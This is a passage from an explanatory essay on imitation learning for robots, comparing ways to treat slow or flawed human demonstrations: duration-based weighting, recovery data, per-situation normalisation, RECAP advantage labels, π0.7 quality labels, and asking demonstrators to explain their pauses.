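A demonstration can also be slow because something went wrong and the person fixed it. If the cup slips and picking it up again adds 3 seconds to a 10-second demonstration, the demonstration's weight falls by 45 per cent. Yet a cloned policy also makes errors, and it needs examples of how to recover from them.

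Sojib and colleagues write that policies trained on mixed data benefit from the recovery strategies and wider range of states in non-expert demonstrations, even when the demonstrator fails the task. They also warn that demonstrations that stray too far can lead a policy into states it can't get out of, and they claim that total spectral power captures this trade-off. But that score mostly reflects duration, so three seconds of recovery would score about the same as three seconds of wandering in the same area.

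The paper they cite for the benefit makes a narrower claim. Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025), in *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that non-expert data can teach recovery, but that conventional imitation learning fails to use it effectively. Their method, RISE, needs to know which recordings come from experts:

1. Give every recorded step a reward of 1 if it comes from an expert and 0 if it doesn't.
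2. Learn the value of each action, which is its reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to.
3. Train a policy on all the data. At run time, draw several actions from it and carry out the one with the highest value.

A clumsy movement earns no reward itself, but it gets credit if it eventually leads back to a state from which the robot can follow the experts' recordings, and none if it never does. With a discount of 0.99 per step, for example, a state 20 steps away from such a state has 82 per cent of its value.

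Two recordings rarely pass through exactly the same state, so Huang and colleagues also make the policy respond similarly in nearby states. This gives the policy more actions to choose from and makes it easier to join recordings. They report much better recovery in simulated tasks and in assembling furniture with a real robot.

A team can record recoveries on purpose. *RaC* (2025) treats recovery as another skill for people to demonstrate, and scales it up alongside full demonstrations and corrections without changing the training objective. A team that does this loses less by dropping hesitant recordings.

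But more recovery data isn't always better, because a policy can apparently learn to make recovery movements when nothing has gone wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), people took over from a robot either after a mistake or before one, and their corrections served as training data. Across 12 combinations of task and dataset size, with ten successful runs each, policies trained on the late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, compared with 21 for those trained on the early corrections.

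### Comparing like with like

One remedy is to judge a demonstration's tempo only against similar ones. A team could model the duration as

$$\log T=\mu+a_{\text{situation}}+b_{\text{person}}+e$$

and base the weight on the remainder $e$. In the examples with two free spots and with one slow person, the model explains all of the extra time, so every demonstration gets the same weight and nothing is lost. Kulkarni and colleagues already do something similar for whole datasets when they combine their scores with *Re-Mix*. They standardise the scores within each dataset, and divide by the sum of its weights, so a dataset doesn't lose influence just because all of its recordings are rough.

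This doesn't help the careful route, because the same people in the same scene still take longer when they use it. The team would have to identify the two routes and compare each demonstration only with others that took the same one.

Correcting for the person also hides real differences in skill. In robomimic, each operator belongs to one skill tier, so a corrected score would keep about as many demonstrations from the worst operators as from the best. This would remove most of what makes duration useful on that dataset.

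The model needs each demonstration labeled with the person who gave it and the situation, and it needs several recordings of each combination of person and situation. A hundred demonstrations by five people in ten arrangements of objects leave only two per combination. If one person recorded all the ambiguous scenes, the model can't separate that person's pace from the effect of the scene.

Sojib and colleagues' microwave study adjusted for differences between people but not between situations, and its filter left only 9 to 12 demonstrations per participant. If four of one person's 15 demonstrations had started from an awkward position, the filter would probably have dropped all four.

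A simpler safeguard is to fix each situation's share of the training weight in advance and let fluency affect only how that share is divided among its demonstrations. The scenes with two free spots would keep their 20 per cent, and a filter would keep the faster half of each group, leaving 40 clear demonstrations and 10 ambiguous ones. A team could similarly guarantee each demonstrator a share.

Guaranteeing each group of demonstrations a minimum share of the weight still requires someone to define the groups. It also protects rare groups that should be removed, such as a few recordings in which the gripper was faulty. Very small groups are also a problem, because a single demonstration guaranteed 5 per cent of the weight comes up so often in training that the policy may memorise it. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest combining smoothness with measures of coverage or diversity, but leave this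 to future work.

### Labelling quality instead of dropping data

Physical Intelligence, the company behind the openpi code, has moved towards keeping flawed data and telling the policy how good it is. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP. They object that weighted training discards or heavily down-weights much of the data, which makes it a kind of filter. RECAP works as follows:

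1. A network learns to predict, from the camera images and the instruction, how many steps remain until the task succeeds. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
2. For each recorded action, the program compares what happened with what the network predicted. The difference is the action's *advantage*.
3. The policy trains on everything, with a text label that marks each action's advantage as positive or negative, depending on a threshold set for the task.
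4. At run time, the robot's prompt asks for positive advantage.

RECAP still penalizes slowness by subtracting one point for every step. But the network's prediction depends on the scene. If everyone takes 20 seconds when both spots are free, the network learns to predict that time, and those demonstrations are no more likely than others to get a negative label. RECAP should therefore largely avoid the loss of coverage.

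Conditioning on advantage could suppress the careful route more than weighting does. At 50 steps per second, the direct route takes 500 steps and the careful one 750, and the average across demonstrations is 650. The direct route therefore has an advantage of 150 steps and the careful one −100. If the threshold lies between these values, a robot conditioned on positive advantage goes over the laptop nearly every time, whereas the weighted policy still went around it 36 per cent of the time.

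However, RECAP also learns from failures. If the direct route fails one time in four and the careful one never does, the careful route scores higher once the penalty for failure exceeds 1,000 steps. A weight based on duration can't balance speed against the risk of failure.

This method doesn't help slow demonstrators, because the network that predicts the remaining time has no information about who is demonstrating. It predicts an average pace, so most of a slow person's actions look worse than predicted.

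In a test on folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, which gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage. Trained on the same robot data, the weighted version reached a reasonable success rate but was much slower and completed far fewer tasks per hour. The two versions started from different pre-trained models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

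When Amin and colleagues first adapted the model to a new task, they found that marking every demonstration of that task as positive worked slightly better, which also supports treating demonstrations equally.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) added more detailed labels. Each training example can be labelled with the episode's length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that segment. People supply the quality scores and mistake labels. The data includes failures, slow demonstrations and attempts by earlier models. At run time, the model is prompted with a quality score of 5, no mistakes, and a short episode length, at the 15th percentile for the task.

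One experiment compared filtering with labelling. The researchers ranked human demonstrations of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent and on all of them, with and without labels. Adding worse demonstrations could make the model worse without labels, but with labels it kept improving as the data grew, even though the average quality fell. This is good evidence that slow and flawed recordings contain something useful, at least for a large model on this task. It doesn't show whether the useful part was recoveries, rare situations, alternative methods or just more data.

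The speed labels also let the team reverse its choice later. The model still learns the careful route, and a user who asks for a slower speed may get it back. The default, though, is to request one of the fastest episode lengths, which favours the direct route and, for the same reason, reduces the influence of slow demonstrators' preferences. The label groups episode lengths into intervals of 500 steps, or 10 seconds on most of the company's robots, so a two-second pause changes the label of only about one demonstration in five.

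Scenes where every demonstration is slow create a different problem. If every demonstration with two free spots took 20 seconds, a prompt specifying 10 seconds in such a scene is a combination that was absent from training, and the model may or may not handle it. Ai and colleagues leave out all of these labels in 15 per cent of training examples, so a team could also leave them out of the prompt in such scenes and accept slower movement.

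The prompt can also contain an instruction for the next step, such as putting the cup in the right-hand spot, supplied by a person or a separate high-level policy. A team could train that high-level policy with every demonstration weighted equally, so that slow people influence where the cup goes as much as anyone else, and use the quality labels only for how the arm moves. Ai and colleagues didn't test this division, but it would address the main objection to weighting people by their fluency.

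These methods need a lot of human labor and large datasets or models. RECAP relies on people to judge success, step in and reset the scene, and its pre-training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. π0.7 has about five billion parameters and needs people to score episodes and mark mistakes. A laboratory with 100 recordings could add a quality label to a small policy, but the published results don't show that this would help at that scale.

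### Asking the demonstrator

Demonstrators who pause usually know why. In *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration*, Ajaykumar and Huang (2023) asked 11 people to talk while guiding a robot arm by hand through six tasks, such as stacking, pouring and inserting objects. The researchers also recorded where the participants looked and how hard they pushed.

One participant explained a stop by saying, "I'm taking a pause to find out the right angle". Others said that one of the arm's joints had reached its limit, that a grip was bad, or that they weren't sure an object would go in. Some made it clear they were only trying things out. When people had trouble with a movement, they tended to look back and forth between the robot's joints and the object. A recording of the gripper's path would show little of this.

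Most of the doubts that Ajaykumar and Huang quote are about whether a movement will work. None is about a choice between two equally good options, perhaps because most of the tasks had a fixed goal. Still, these doubts suggest that not every pause marks a free choice. The study was short and preliminary, and Ajaykumar and Huang didn't count how often each kind of remark occurred or train a robot on the remarks.

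Talking also takes attention and may slow people down, which would distort any score based on tempo. Asking afterwards avoids that. In the example with two free spots, the 100 demonstrations last 20 minutes, and a ten-second question after each of the 20 slowest would add a little over three minutes. If the person says the other spot would have been fine, the team can also record that placement, which takes 20 seconds each time. If the person was struggling with a joint limit, the team can cut the pause from the recording. People's explanations may be wrong, particularly when they answer long afterwards, and the method doesn't work for datasets whose demonstrators are no longer available.
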